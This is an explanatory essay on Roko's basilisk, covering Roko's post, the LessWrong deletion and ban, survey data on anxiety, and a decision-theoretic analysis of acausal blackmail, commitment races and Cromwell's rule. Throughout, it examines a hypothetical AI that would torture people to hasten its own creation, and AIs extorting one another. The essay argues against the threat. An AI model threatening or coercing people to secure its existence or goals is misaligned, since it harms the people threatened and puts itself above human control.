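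### What Roko wanted people to do

Rob Bensinger (2015), in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, says that Roko was arguing against building the AI, although retellings usually present the basilisk as a reason to help build it. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would make people storm the gates of Yudkowsky's institute rather than donate to it, Roko agreed and wrote "I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks". He wanted the institute to change its plans so that the AI could not use threats against people who were trying to reduce existential risks.

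Bensinger thinks people misunderstand Roko's post because its claim can lead to two conclusions. Roko claimed that if people built this kind of AI, it might punish those who hadn't given enough. Someone who accepts this can conclude that it is safer to give, or that nobody should build such an AI. Roko drew the second conclusion, so his post was an objection to a design. It becomes a wager argument only if one concludes that it is safer to give. Bensinger also notes that articles describing the basilisk as a way to get donations never name anyone who used it that way.

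Bensinger was defending LessWrong, but the evidence for his reading is good, because it includes Roko's own words and RationalWiki quotes the same recommendation. The lottery scheme complicates his reading a little, because Roko was also telling existing donors how to protect themselves, and when someone asked whether he was really following the scheme, he answered "sure".

### How it compares with Pascal's wager

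The popular version of the basilisk has all four parts of a wager argument.

| | Pascal's wager | Roko's basilisk, popular version |
|---|---|---|
| Threat hypothesis | God exists and treats believers and unbelievers differently | A well-meaning AI will exist and punish those who knew about it and did not help |
| Stake | An infinite reward and, on some readings, an infinite punishment | A huge but finite punishment |
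| Credence needed | Anything above zero | Enough for the punishment to outweigh the cost of helping |
| Decision rule | Maximise expected utility | Maximise expected utility |

RationalWiki notes that complying costs more than in Pascal's case, since it could take every penny a person has. Roko's post also offered no heaven, and those who complied would only escape punishment. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* describes a "vengeful Almighty" in both arguments, but Roko's AI was supposed to punish people because the expectation of punishment would have saved lives, not out of revenge.

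Roko did not think the probability was tiny. In a later comment, he suggested about 1 in 500, twice the risk of fire in the earlier insurance example. Anyone who accepted that figure would have an ordinary reason to worry, but Roko had no past cases from which to estimate it.

The AI has no reason to threaten people who have never thought of it, because the threat can't influence them. Roko imagined a future of "fun and plenty" for people who were ignoring the problem and a living hell for perhaps the less generous half of those already working on it. If his argument were sound, explaining it to someone would put that person in danger, whereas Pascal could think he was helping an unbeliever by explaining the wager. The name "Roko's basilisk" refers to this danger. A basilisk is a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, and in David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT" it is an image that destroys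 the mind of anyone who sees it. A LessWrong user noticed the resemblance to Langford's story, and another coined the name in early 2011.

People who help to build the AI make it more likely to exist. Wagering for God has no such effect on whether God exists, so Pascal can use the same credence p in both rows of his table. A single small donor makes a negligible difference, and she might reason that the AI is coming anyway and that it would be safer to have helped. But if everyone reasons like this, together they build the AI they fear. Nobody would be punished if everyone refused, because there would be no AI. The novelist Charles Stross, whom RationalWiki cites, doubted that individuals would bear much responsibility. He argued that if the AI developed by repeatedly improving a simpler program, people alive today would have only a very indirect part in its existence.

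**The punishment may fall on copies.** A donor who lived long enough could be punished herself, but the AI might arrive centuries after her death. It would then have to reconstruct her mind and punish the copy. RationalWiki objects that the information needed for an accurate copy would no longer exist. To have a selfish reason to comply, the donor would also have to care about the copy as she cares about herself. Yudkowsky holds that a sufficiently exact copy of a person is that person, and many of the people upset by the argument seem to have agreed. Someone who thinks of the copy as a stranger might still want to spare it, as the victim of Yudkowsky's mugger wants to spare the simulated people.

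### The deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky responded in the comments by calling Roko an idiot, partly in capital letters. According to RationalWiki, he deleted the post and the whole discussion within four hours. He also banned the subject from LessWrong until October 2015.

His reasons at the time were that he wanted to spare people "horrible nightmares" and did not want to give "distant superintelligences" a motive to blackmail anyone who thought about them in enough detail. He doubted that anyone, including himself, knew enough detail for that to happen. In the notice that replaced the post, he wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", which would justify removing it even if everything in it was false.

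Yudkowsky later explained on Reddit that he had never thought Roko's scenario was right, since an AI that followed humanity's extrapolated values would obviously not torture people. He had worried that somebody might find a variant that worked. Reading about the idea could do people no good and might harm them, so he thought the decent thing was not to spread it. He said he had been so angry because Roko believed the idea might be dangerous and posted it on the public internet anyway. He called his outburst foolish and the deletion "a huge mistake".

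Yudkowsky's later explanations are consistent with his original comment, in which he was already more worried about blackmail in general than about Roko's particular AI. But he wrote them after years of ridicule. Outsiders understandably got the impression that he believed in the threat, because he had written in capitals that people must not think about superintelligences in too much detail.

The ban drew attention to the argument and kept users from explaining on the forum why they rejected it. For several years most people learned about the episode from RationalWiki, whose editors, according to LessWrong, had trouble following Roko's reasoning and thought he was promoting Yudkowsky's project. A 2014 *Slate* article called the basilisk "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". The ban also hurt the worried readers it was meant to protect. RationalWiki says that the deleted discussions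 were full of counterarguments, and that these readers began emailing its editors for help because they could not discuss the subject on LessWrong.

### How many people were distressed?

Roko reported that one person at Yudkowsky's institute had suffered terrible nightmares about being punished, so at least one person was frightened before the post appeared. Yudkowsky's deletion notice mentioned "at least some readers". *Slate* reported Yudkowsky as saying that several users had come to "the point of breakdown", in a passage that West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026) reproduces.

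Defenders of LessWrong think accounts of a community frightened by the basilisk are exaggerated. The writer Gwern, a longtime user, said that only a few people there seemed to take it very seriously, and that outsiders who claimed to know exactly whom it affected didn't know any such people. LessWrong argues that the articles cite no evidence of a frightened community except the moderators' actions.

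The only numbers on how many people have worried about the basilisk come from a 2016 survey in which current and former LessWrong users reported whether they had ever felt "any sort of anxiety" about it.

| Answer | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Never anxious about it | 79.4% | 1,275 |
| Anxious, but inclined to worry about everything | 11.8% | 189 |
| Anxious | 8.8% | 142 |

About one respondent in five had felt some anxiety. As RationalWiki points out, the respondents chose whether to take part, so the figures may not represent the whole community. A passing worry counted the same as months of nightmares, so the survey can't show how many people were seriously distressed. It doesn't show how many believed the argument either, since RationalWiki describes people who suffered badly even though they were fairly sure the idea was silly.

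In 2025 *The New York Times* reported that Ziz LaSota, a blogger associated with a group called the Zizians, had been preoccupied with Roko's basilisk. The newspaper quoted LaSota's blog, in which LaSota recalled coming to expect to be tortured "until the end of the universe by a coalition of all unfriendly A ..." for continuing to try to save the world.

This is almost the reverse of Roko's scenario. His AI was friendly and punished people for doing too little to save the world, whereas LaSota feared that hostile AIs would punish people for trying. The passage is evidence of what LaSota believed, but doesn't show that the basilisk caused anything LaSota or the group did. The article also quoted Anna Salamon, director of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. She was concerned about a broader habit of thinking that AI will either bring utopia or kill everyone,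 which she called "a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics".

### Religion and public argument

The anthropologist Beth Singler treats the episode as an example of implicit religion, meaning commitments that take a religious form among people who may not consider themselves religious. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, she examines how LessWrong users reacted to the post and how people come to expect a future superintelligence to be a being with its own aims. She is interested in the tension between the forum's open atheism and its return to religious themes. RationalWiki makes the comparison more bluntly, suggesting that readers substitute "God" for "artificial intelligence" and "prayer" for "acausal trade".

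The argument's resemblance to a sermon about hell may help explain why it frightened people and spread. The resemblance doesn't show which premise is false. Such an argument can still be right about how a machine would behave, so one has to examine the decision theory separately.

In 2026 critics were still using the basilisk to discredit people who warn about AI. In July, West Coast Stat Views quoted the software commentator Carl Brown, who brought it up in an attack on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote. Brown conceded that some people who fear AI reject every version of the basilisk, but he thought the story still showed what enormous powers they imagine a superintelligence would have. The blog added that the basilisk is simply a story about "a vengeful God casting you into hell". But Yudkowsky rejects Roko's scenario, and the warning in the book's title applies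 to everyone, including those who helped build the AI.

In September, Albert Burneko discussed the basilisk in Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026), after two engineers at the AI company Anthropic had warned on Twitter that AI might kill everyone. He accused industry workers who issue such warnings of wanting the public to accept AI as inevitable. The basilisk's "basic trick", he wrote, is to treat the future as fixed, so that people stop asking whether they want to build the machine and ask only how to please it. This is a fair objection to the popular version, in which a donor helps because she assumes the AI is coming anyway. But Roko thought that people could still choose, and urged them not to build an AI that would make such threats.

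## Would such an AI have a reason to carry out the threat?

Suppose the AI exists and has found someone who knew about it in advance and gave nothing. Punishing her would use up resources and could not make the AI arrive any sooner. Under causal decision theory, where an act counts only for what it can cause, the AI should therefore leave her alone. Yudkowsky called this the "most blatant obstacle" to the basilisk in a 2014 reply reproduced on LessWrong.

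Calculations about whether to help the AI often leave out whether it would have a reason to carry out the threat. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Roko's Basilisk* (2025), a blog post, analyses the donor's choice. If p is the probability that the AI will exist, R the reward for helping and P the punishment for not helping, then helping is worthwhile when p × (R + P) is more than it costs. The algebra is right, but it treats P as a given, when P depends on what the AI would choose to do. The post does suggest that an AI with a goal of protecting itself might go through old records and penalise people who had neglected it. But someone who merely failed to send money is no danger to the AI once it is running.

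A commenter on LessWrong's discussion page noticed that causal decision theory does allow one motive, which is that the AI might want to establish its credibility. If people who still oppose it see what it does to those who opposed it earlier, they may give up. This is ordinary deterrence, and it differs greatly from Roko's argument. The AI would have to punish people publicly, since torturing a simulated copy in secret deters nobody, and it could get the same effect by punishing its present opponents. The deterrence would work even if nobody had predicted anything before the AI existed.

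### Choosing a policy instead of an act

The causal objection assumes that the AI decides about each punishment when the time comes. An AI might instead choose a general policy and stick to it, which can give different results. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) shows this with a case in which an AI is blackmailed.

The AI in their example trades on the stock market. A researcher gets hold of its source code and can predict its actions perfectly. He has written a virus that will crash the market, and cost him and the AI at least 150 million dollars each, unless the AI sends him 100 million dollars within a day. He will release the virus only if he is quite sure that the AI will pay.

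Once the virus is out, an AI that follows causal decision theory will pay, because it would lose 100 million by paying and 150 million by refusing. The researcher can see this in the AI's code, so he releases the virus. If the AI's policy were never to pay, he would see that too and would not release the virus, and the AI would lose nothing.

Here choosing a policy protects the victim, but it can also help a blackmailer, as it helped Bob get Alice's money. This is why Yudkowsky did not think the causal objection was enough. He had proposed timeless decision theory partly because he doubted that two rational players must defect against each other in the prisoner's dilemma. He wrote that most challenges to the claim that they must defect are implicitly challenges to the obvious reason why the basilisk fails.

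Causal decision theory still has defenders. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and says that any viable theory must also work for ordinary, real problems. But whether the basilisk would carry out its threat depends more on which theory it follows than on which theory is correct.

A very intelligent AI that started with causal decision theory might notice that it does badly in cases like these and rewrite itself. According to Soares and Fallenstein, causal decision theory would recommend such changes only for problems that begin after the rewriting. If the AI is about to play the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself that hasn't been made yet, it does better to rewrite itself now so that both versions will cooperate. Causal decision theory recommends this because the rewriting causes the copy to cooperate. But if someone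 copied the AI's original code last week and is using that copy to predict it, the AI still treats the prediction as a fixed fact that its choice can't affect.

Roko's donor made up her mind before the AI existed, so an AI that began with causal decision theory would have no reason to modify itself to punish her. An AI with a reason to punish her would need a different decision theory from the start, either because its designers had chosen one or because its training happened to produce one.

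Training can affect a model's views on decision theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports an experiment on Kimi K2.6, a Chinese language model. The researchers trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, in prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Afterwards, the model was more sympathetic to causal decision theory, even in abstract discussion. The researchers call this an initial demonstration, and what a model endorses in conversation may not predict how a far more powerful one would act. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every advanced AI will end up with the decision theory that Roko's argument requires.

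### When a threat pays

Now consider an AI that does choose policies. Let b be what it gains if a person helps, c what it costs to punish someone who doesn't, and q the chance that the threat secures her help. With probability q, the AI gains b and has nobody to punish. Otherwise it gets no help and has to pay c. Threatening her pays only if

q × b > (1 − q) × c

If b = 100 and c = 1, and the threat has an even chance of working, the AI expects to gain 50 and spend 0.5. It breaks even when the chance of the threat working is c ÷ (b + c), which is 1/101, or slightly less than 1%. So the AI could come out slightly ahead even if 99 people in 100 ignored the threat, because it would gain 0.01 × 100 = 1 and spend 0.99 × 1 = 0.99.

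If the person's policy is never to give in, q is 0. The AI gains 0 × 100 = 0 and loses 1 × 1 = 1, so it does better to leave her alone. Raising b to a million doesn't help, because the gain is still 0. A worse punishment doesn't help either, and would probably take more resources to carry out. In Pascal's mugging, a larger stake can always make up for a smaller probability, but a blackmailer who responds to incentives gains nothing by raising the stakes against someone who will always refuse.

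But the AI has to know she will refuse. If b is a million and c is 1, the threat is worth making whenever q is above roughly 1 in a million, and few people could convince anyone that they are that unlikely to give in.

Nobody knows what b and c would be for the AI in Roko's argument. One donor's money would hardly change when it arrived, but a well-meaning AI might put a high value on even a small change, since arriving one second earlier could save one or two lives. The same good values would raise c, because the AI would have to count the victim's suffering. An AI that was indifferent to suffering would have a smaller c, but it wouldn't care about saving lives either, so it would need some other reason to want to exist sooner.

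Refusing to pay can also be the worse policy if the blackmailer makes mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, discuss a blackmailer who demands 1,000 dollars and threatens damage of a million. Suppose she tries to threaten only people who will pay, but wrongly threatens a refuser 0.09% of the time. The refuser then expects to lose 0.0009 × 1,000,000 = 900 dollars, which is still better than a certain loss of 1,000. If the error rate were 0.2%, the refuser would expect to lose 2,000 dollars, and paying would be cheaper. A larger threatened loss therefore matters to the victim, even when it gives the blackmailer no extra reason to make the threat.

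### What acausal blackmail requires

Alice, in LessWrong's example, had read Bob's source code, so there was no doubt about what she knew. For a threat to work in the same way on an ordinary person, at least three things have to be true:

- She can predict the policy of this particular AI.
- The AI's policy depends on her prediction, so that it punishes because being predictable in this way gets it help.
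- She and the AI both know this about each other.

A person alive today has no source code to read and doesn't know who will build the AI, how it will work or what goals it will have. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail, even if they tried.

A person who fears the threat might not have to predict everything a superintelligence would do. Most of its mind would have nothing to do with punishing donors, and the reasoning that does is short enough to fit in a forum post. But she could understand that reasoning and still be wrong about whether the AI would accept it. The AI might see a flaw she missed or a better way to get what it wants. It might also work through the argument to understand human beings and then ignore its conclusion.

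Suppose 100 people read an article about the basilisk and 5 of them send money because it frightens them. They would send the money whatever the AI's real policy turned out to be. A policy of punishing would therefore bring in no extra donations, and the AI would have to punish the other 95 people.

Carrying out the punishment is worthwhile only if an AI that really punishes gets more donations than one that doesn't, but the difference could be small. If a real policy of punishing raised the number of donors from 5 to 6, then with b = 100 and c = 1 the AI would gain 100 and spend 94 on punishment. Soares and Fallenstein also caution that such problems don't require a perfect predictor, and say it seems prudent to cooperate with an opponent who will match one's move 90% of the time.

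There must still be some connection between the AI's policy and today's donors, and it is hard to say what it would be. The donors can't inspect the future AI's code, and its policy can't change the articles they read. An AI that had learned from human writing might reason somewhat like people who read that writing, and this common source is perhaps the best candidate for a connection. But the same writing also contains many reasons not to punish anyone.

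This kind of connection is easy to confuse with a weaker one. *Functional Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with a homeowner who has heard a rumour that termites will cost her a million dollars. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter asking for 1,000 dollars only if either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't. Once she has the letter, paying would mean that she has no termites, so evidential decision theory, which treats a choice as evidence about the world, tells her to pay. But paying has no effect on whether she has termites, so causal and functional decision theory both tell her to keep her money. Someone who takes her own fear of the basilisk as a sign that it is real, and donates to get rid of the sign, makes the same mistake as a homeowner who pays.

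A blackmailing AI would do best if people believed the threat, sent the money and never found out that it was a bluff. The AI would then have the money without having to punish anyone. Yudkowsky compared this to persuading the other player in a prisoner's dilemma to cooperate and then defecting. To rule out a bluff, a donor would need to know a great deal about the AI. If she cannot tell a real threat from a bluff, the AI gains nothing by making the threat real.

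Two AIs that could read each other's code might overcome this, but they would also need a reason to try. Yudkowsky could see why two agents who wanted to cooperate would work hard to establish trust, but not why a victim would work as hard to give her blackmailer an incentive to hurt her. A similar argument on LessWrong is that following through on acausal blackmail requires a great deal of shared information and trust, which doesn't seem to exist between the AI and the people it is supposed to threaten.

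Recent research on language models doesn't suggest that this kind of reasoning is easy even for machines. Chan (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings*, studied situations in which agents influence each other without communicating. A commenter thought the work showed that models were inclined to reason in the required way, but also thought they would need further, possibly quite advanced, abilities to do so successfully with a different model.

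Yudkowsky said in his reply that there were other obstacles, which he was withholding in case somebody found a way around the ones he had described. Other people can't give much weight to arguments they haven't seen. The obstacles he described are enough to show that the basilisk doesn't work as Roko presented it, but they depend on what people can know about a future AI, which could change as its design becomes clearer.

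### How to refuse

In his angry 2010 comment, Yudkowsky had already proposed accepting every acausal trade that benefits both sides and ignoring all acausal blackmail. He called this an "obvious equilibrium" but admitted that nobody could yet formally derive it from timeless decision theory.

He later explained more precisely how to deal with unreasonable demands, using the ultimatum game. Two players have 10 dollars to divide. One demands a share, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about the money on offer would accept 1 dollar rather than nothing, so a player who knew this would demand 9.

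Yudkowsky considers 5 dollars fair. If the other player demands 6, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. At exactly 5/6, the demand would earn 5/6 × 6 = 5 dollars on average, the same as asking for a fair share. Slightly below that, it earns less. The same rule covers larger demands:

| Demand | Chance of accepting | Average for the player who demands | Average for the player who responds |
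|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 4.98 | 3.32 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 4.96 | 1.24 |
| 9 | 0.55 | 4.95 | 0.55 |

A greedy player never does better than a fair one, so there is no reason to be greedy. A responder who sometimes accepts unfair offers also does better than one who always rejects them, averaging 3.32 dollars instead of nothing when the other player demands 6 dollars. This is useful when the two players honestly disagree about what is fair. The greedy player gains nothing by announcing in advance that he will never take less than 6 dollars, because the chance of acceptance depends only on the size of the demand.

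Yudkowsky was writing about bargaining, not the basilisk, as LessWrong points out. A similar calculation works for blackmail, but the blackmailer's fair share is what he would have had without making a threat. With b = 100 and c = 1, the AI does no better than it would have without the threat, as long as the person gives in less than 1 time in 101. She could therefore use a mixed strategy, letting a chance device decide, and give in very occasionally without making the threat profitable. But she would have to know b and c to calculate how often, and somebody who knows neither is safer never giving in.

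In the same comment, Yudkowsky discussed "utility function inverters", agents that pressure others by threatening to do whatever their targets would hate most. He thought sane agents should firmly oppose them, because nobody wants to live in a world full of them. An AI that tortured people for failing to donate would be one. If other powerful agents shared Yudkowsky's view, punishing anyone would also damage the AI's reputation with them.

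### Races to commit first

If a policy of refusal can defeat a threat, then a policy of threatening people regardless of how they respond might defeat refusal. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes agents that care only about the consequences of their current options, and calls them both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who might give in, and they give in to any credible threat. When two of them meet, the one that commits first has a great advantage. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window while the other watches.

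If both drivers throw out their steering wheels at once, they crash. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each think about the problem for a while and then commit themselves to punishing bullies severely. But their definitions of bullying differ slightly, because they are based on two different standard formulas for dividing things fairly. Years later they meet, each sees the other's demands as bullying, and they go to war. The incentive to commit early makes such mistakes more likely, because an agent may commit before it has thought enough. Kokotajlo says he isn't certain how serious the problem is.

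Who commits "first" here depends on what each side knows, not on dates, so a person alive today doesn't necessarily commit first just by deciding before the AI exists. If she accurately imagines the AI's threat before deciding how she will respond to threats, the AI's policy has in effect come first. But if the AI works out that she will refuse before it chooses a policy, her policy has come first. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's 2010 advice not to think about distant blackmailers in detail. It also suggests that deciding beforehand to refuse is better than trying to out-think each new version of the threat.

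Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races happen only between agents that will "act like idiots" when they meet an opponent who seems committed. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, argues something similar. It says that superintelligent agents can take as long as they like to choose a commitment, provided that they don't simulate each other first. It adds that the damage can be limited if both ask for slightly too much. In its example, two agents each commit to taking 51% of a pie and to destroying some of the other's share if they get less, and each ends up with 47%.

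Within days the post's author found what might be a fatal flaw. A careful agent could gain by making an exception and giving in to an opponent that had made itself unable to back down, as long as the opponent hadn't known about the exception when it did so. If enough agents adopt this exception, making oneself unable to back down becomes a winning strategy after all, and agents again have a reason to race to do it. The problem is easy to miss because an opponent that knew nothing about the exception can't have been responding to it. The author still hoped that the proposal would keep small conflicts from growing, but no longer claimed that agents could easily avoid acausal influence.

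A person who defies an AI with a policy of punishing refusal would be like the other driver in Chicken. If the AI had committed itself to the policy blindly, it would punish her even though the policy was a mistake and punishing her gained it nothing. Refusal therefore removes the incentive to make threats, but it does not guarantee safety from an agent that has already made one.

Researchers worry about this mainly because AIs may one day threaten each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that letting AIs make binding promises may also let them make credible threats, and so practise extortion. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026), DiGiovanni gives the example of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before seeing what the other has done.

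One remedy in DiGiovanni's agenda is for an AI to give its successor a surrogate goal, which the successor cares about slightly more than its real one. Blackmailers then threaten the surrogate goal, and if the successor refuses to give in and they carry out the threat, the real goal is unharmed. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* describes an attempt to build this into language models, partly through prompts. The agenda leaves open when each side would find it worthwhile to go along with this. It also suggests that greater capability may not correct an AI's attitudes to decision theory, so the attitudes of early systems could affect what later ones do.

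Whether logical decision theories are immune to blackmail is also an open question. According to LessWrong, nobody has formally shown that an agent using one would give in, or worked out which situations would make it vulnerable. LessWrong adds that if the agent were vulnerable, that would suggest it wasn't using the best theory. This is a reasonable standard for judging a theory, but it doesn't prove that any existing theory meets it. People don't follow any of these theories consistently, so a proof of immunity wouldn't necessarily apply to them.

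### Could the threat work on people anyway?

A few people who have studied the basilisk closely still think it might work on human beings. One of their arguments is that almost everyone rejects it, but for different reasons, none of which seems decisive. This is less worrying than it sounds, because the threat works only if several conditions all hold. People can disagree about which condition fails and all be right that the conclusion doesn't follow.

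Their claim that people are bad at refusing threats is stronger. Governments negotiate with kidnappers, and many believers have changed how they live out of fear of hell. The calculation with q = 0 describes someone with an unusually firm policy, and an AI that threatened the whole population could expect some people to give in. But most of them would help even if the AI never punished anyone, just as the five frightened donors would have paid anyway. Fear doesn't always make people help, either. Roko's fear led him to oppose building the AI.

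They also argue that punishment might take a superintelligence almost no resources, especially if it punished only a small random sample of the people who had refused. Punishing 1 refuser in 1,000 would reduce the expected use of resources by a factor of 1,000, but it would reduce each person's expected punishment by the same factor. To keep the threat as strong, the AI would have to make the punishment 1,000 times worse, which might be possible for a machine that could run simulations for as long as it liked. If punishment takes fewer resources, a threat is worthwhile at a lower value of q, but the AI still needs some reason to think that its real policy affects what people do.

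The disapproval of other powerful agents might not protect humans. Superintelligent AIs could have rules against threatening each other but leave people out of them, much as people leave animals out of their agreements. Nobody knows what such agents would be like, so neither side can say much about how likely this is.

The remaining argument appeals to the size of the punishment. On this view, a person who gives the basilisk a 0.1% chance and ignores it would bitterly regret doing so if she were wrong, so anyone who tells her not to worry should have to prove that the basilisk is impossible. Nobody can prove that, because an AI might have committed itself too early or have a goal of punishing people for its own sake. Such an AI would need no incentive to punish, and a policy of refusal would have no effect on it.

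Someone can therefore accept every objection so far and still think there is, say, a 1 in a billion chance that the AI would carry out the threat. If she thinks the punishment would be bad enough, she again faces a wager argument, and it no longer depends on Roko's theory of how the AI would reason.

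## Why can a doubter not simply say that the probability is zero?

Someone with good reasons for rejecting a threat hypothesis will usually admit that she could be wrong. Suppose she has three independent objections to the basilisk, any one of which would defeat it, and she is 99.9% sure of each. The chance that all three fail is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a billion. With thirty objections as good as these, it would be 1 in 10^90. If the threatened loss is infinite, the expected loss is infinite at that probability, just as it is at 1 in 10. If the threatened loss is finite, a mugger can always name a larger one to make up for the low probability.

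A wager argument is hard to refute on its own terms. In most disputes, showing that a claim is very unlikely is enough, but here the person making the argument has already conceded that. The doubter needs a credence of exactly zero, and an objection can give her that only if she is certain it is sound.

### Why waiting for evidence doesn't help

If a threat hypothesis and its rival predict the same observations until the punishment comes, the likelihood ratio for those observations is 1. By Bayes' rule, even a lifetime of uneventful days then doesn't change the doubter's credence in the threat.

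A threat that comes with predictions is different, because evidence can count against it. Suppose a preacher says that God will punish unbelievers and that each year there is a 50% chance of a warning plague of frogs. If he is wrong, the chance of such a plague is 1% a year. A year without frogs has a probability of 0.5 if he is right and 0.99 if he is wrong, so it roughly halves the odds that he is right. After ten years without frogs, the odds have fallen by a factor of more than 900. If he had said that the frogs were certain to come in the first year, a year without them would have reduced the probability that he is right to zero.

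The preacher could protect his claim by adding that the frogs are invisible. *Rationality*, a collection of summaries of Yudkowsky's essays, tells a similar story about a man who says he has a dragon in his garage. When someone goes to look, he says the dragon is invisible. He knows in advance which results he will have to explain away, which suggests that part of him knows there is no dragon. People who warn of punishment by Pascal's God or Roko's AI need no such excuses, because nobody expects to see the punishment before it happens.

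The likelihood ratio is exactly 1 only for observations that both hypotheses predict equally well, and some facts about a threat count against it. A liar is more likely to want five dollars than a man who can simulate 3^^^^3 people, so the request for money is evidence that the man is lying. But evidence like this only lowers the probability that the threat is real and doesn't make it zero.

In *My Wild and Reckless Youth*, Yudkowsky asks why anyone would believe a hypothesis that explains today's evidence no better than "I don't know" does. This is a good reason not to believe in an unverifiable threat, but it doesn't answer a wager argument, which requires only that the doubter give the threat a probability above zero.

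### Cromwell's rule

Some statisticians would advise a doubter against assigning a probability of zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley named this advice "Cromwell's rule", after Oliver Cromwell's appeal to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* defines the rule as giving a probability of 0 only to what logic can show to be false, and a probability of 1 only to what logic can show to be true.

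*Musicians, drunks, and Oliver Cromwell* (Cook, 2008) shows the reason for the rule with an example. A musician claims he can identify composers, and a drunk claims he can predict coin tosses. Each is right 10 times out of 10. Suppose that someone with the claimed ability is always right, and that a guesser has an even chance each time. A guesser would then get all ten right 1 time in 1,024.

| Claim | Credence before | Credence after 10 right answers | After 20 |
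|---|---|---|---|
| The musician can identify composers | 1 in 2 | 99.9% | 99.9999% |
| The drunk can predict coin tosses | 1 in a million | 0.1% | 51% |
| The drunk, to someone who thinks it impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An observer who begins with a probability of 1 in a million will, after twenty correct predictions, think the drunk is about as likely as not to have the ability, while one who begins with zero will still be at zero after a thousand. Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule* quotes Lindley's own example, the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. He recommends a credence of perhaps 1 in a million, because someone with a credence of zero would not believe the claim even if astronauts came back with samples of the cheese.

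The LessWrong post *What can we learn from Bayes about reasoning* states a stronger version, that no prior about anything can be zero. Lindley's exception for logic is sensible, because the standard rules of probability give a contradiction a probability of zero.

The rule against assigning zero probability is meant to keep people able to learn from evidence, which matters much less when there is no evidence to learn from. If a threat hypothesis and its rival predict the same observations until the punishment begins, a credence of 1 in a million will stay as fixed as a credence of zero. Once the punishment had begun, a person with a credence of zero would still deny that it was real, but changing her mind at that point would not help her.

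Cromwell's rule also sets no minimum above zero. A person who gives the basilisk a credence of 1 in 10^1,000 is following it.

### Does Bayesian reasoning punish doubters?

A doubter might still worry that probability theory has its own penalty for refusing to take a possibility seriously. Some defenders of Bayesian reasoning write about laws and penalties, though nobody seems to have claimed explicitly that it punishes doubters. Yudkowsky says in *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* that "the laws of probability are laws, not suggestions", and in *Perpetual Motion Beliefs* he calls one belief "mandatory".

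The laws of probability sometimes require doubt. They require us to believe that a smashed egg has a probability of about zero of putting itself back together, so anyone who expected that to happen would be breaking them. In *Science Isn't Strict Enough*, Yudkowsky gives an example about screening for breast cancer. Of the women who come for screening, 1% have the disease. The test is positive for 80% of the women who have it and for 10% of those who don't. A woman with a positive result therefore has a probability of 0.008 ÷ (0.008 + 0.099) = 7.5% of having cancer. Yudkowsky says that 7.5% is the rational estimate, "not 7.4% or 7.6%". The laws can be that strict here because the example includes every number the calculation needs, whereas nobody has any of those numbers for the basilisk.

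In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, Yudkowsky says that he does not always advise people to make up a probability, apply decision theory to it and act on the result.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley comes closer to describing a penalty for doubt. In a passage quoted in Masrani's *The Credence Assumption*, Thornley argues that people have to assign probabilities to claims about the distant future "on pain of getting Dutch-booked and accuracy-dominated". The first penalty involves bets, and the second involves scores.

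A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation. If she treats her credences as fair prices, she will pay 0.60 for a bet that returns 1 if the claim is true and 0.60 for a bet that returns 1 if it is false, so she loses 0.20 either way.

| | Claim is true | Claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for both bets | −1.20 | −1.20 |
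| Returned by the first bet | 1 | 0 |
| Returned by the second bet | 0 | 1 |
| Total | −0.20 | −0.20 |

She loses 0.20 for certain because her two credences add up to more than 1. A commenter in *nostalgebraist bayes a kinda sorta masterpost* describes behaviour that doesn't fit probability theory as "shooting off your foot", which fits this case. But the doubter hasn't made this mistake. If the doubter's credence in the threat is 0.001 and in its negation 0.999, they add up to 1, and nobody can construct a Dutch book against her. The same is true of credences of 0 and 1.

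A bookmaker can still exploit someone with a credence of zero, though in a weaker way. The doubter thinks a bet on the threat is worthless, so she should be willing to give one away. If she promises, for nothing in return, to pay 1 unit if the threat proves real, she can never gain and might lose. But she will lose only if somebody finds out that the threat is real and comes to collect, which nobody will do if the claim concerns what happens after death.

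**Scoring rules.** A scoring rule grades a forecast once the result is known. The logarithmic rule imposes a penalty of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the forecaster gave to what then happened. In its simplest form, the Brier rule imposes a penalty of (1 − q)². These are the penalties for different credences in a threat:

| Credence in the threat | Logarithmic, if it is real | Brier, if it is real | Logarithmic, if it is not | Brier, if it is not |
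|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 0 | infinite | 1 | 0 | 0 |

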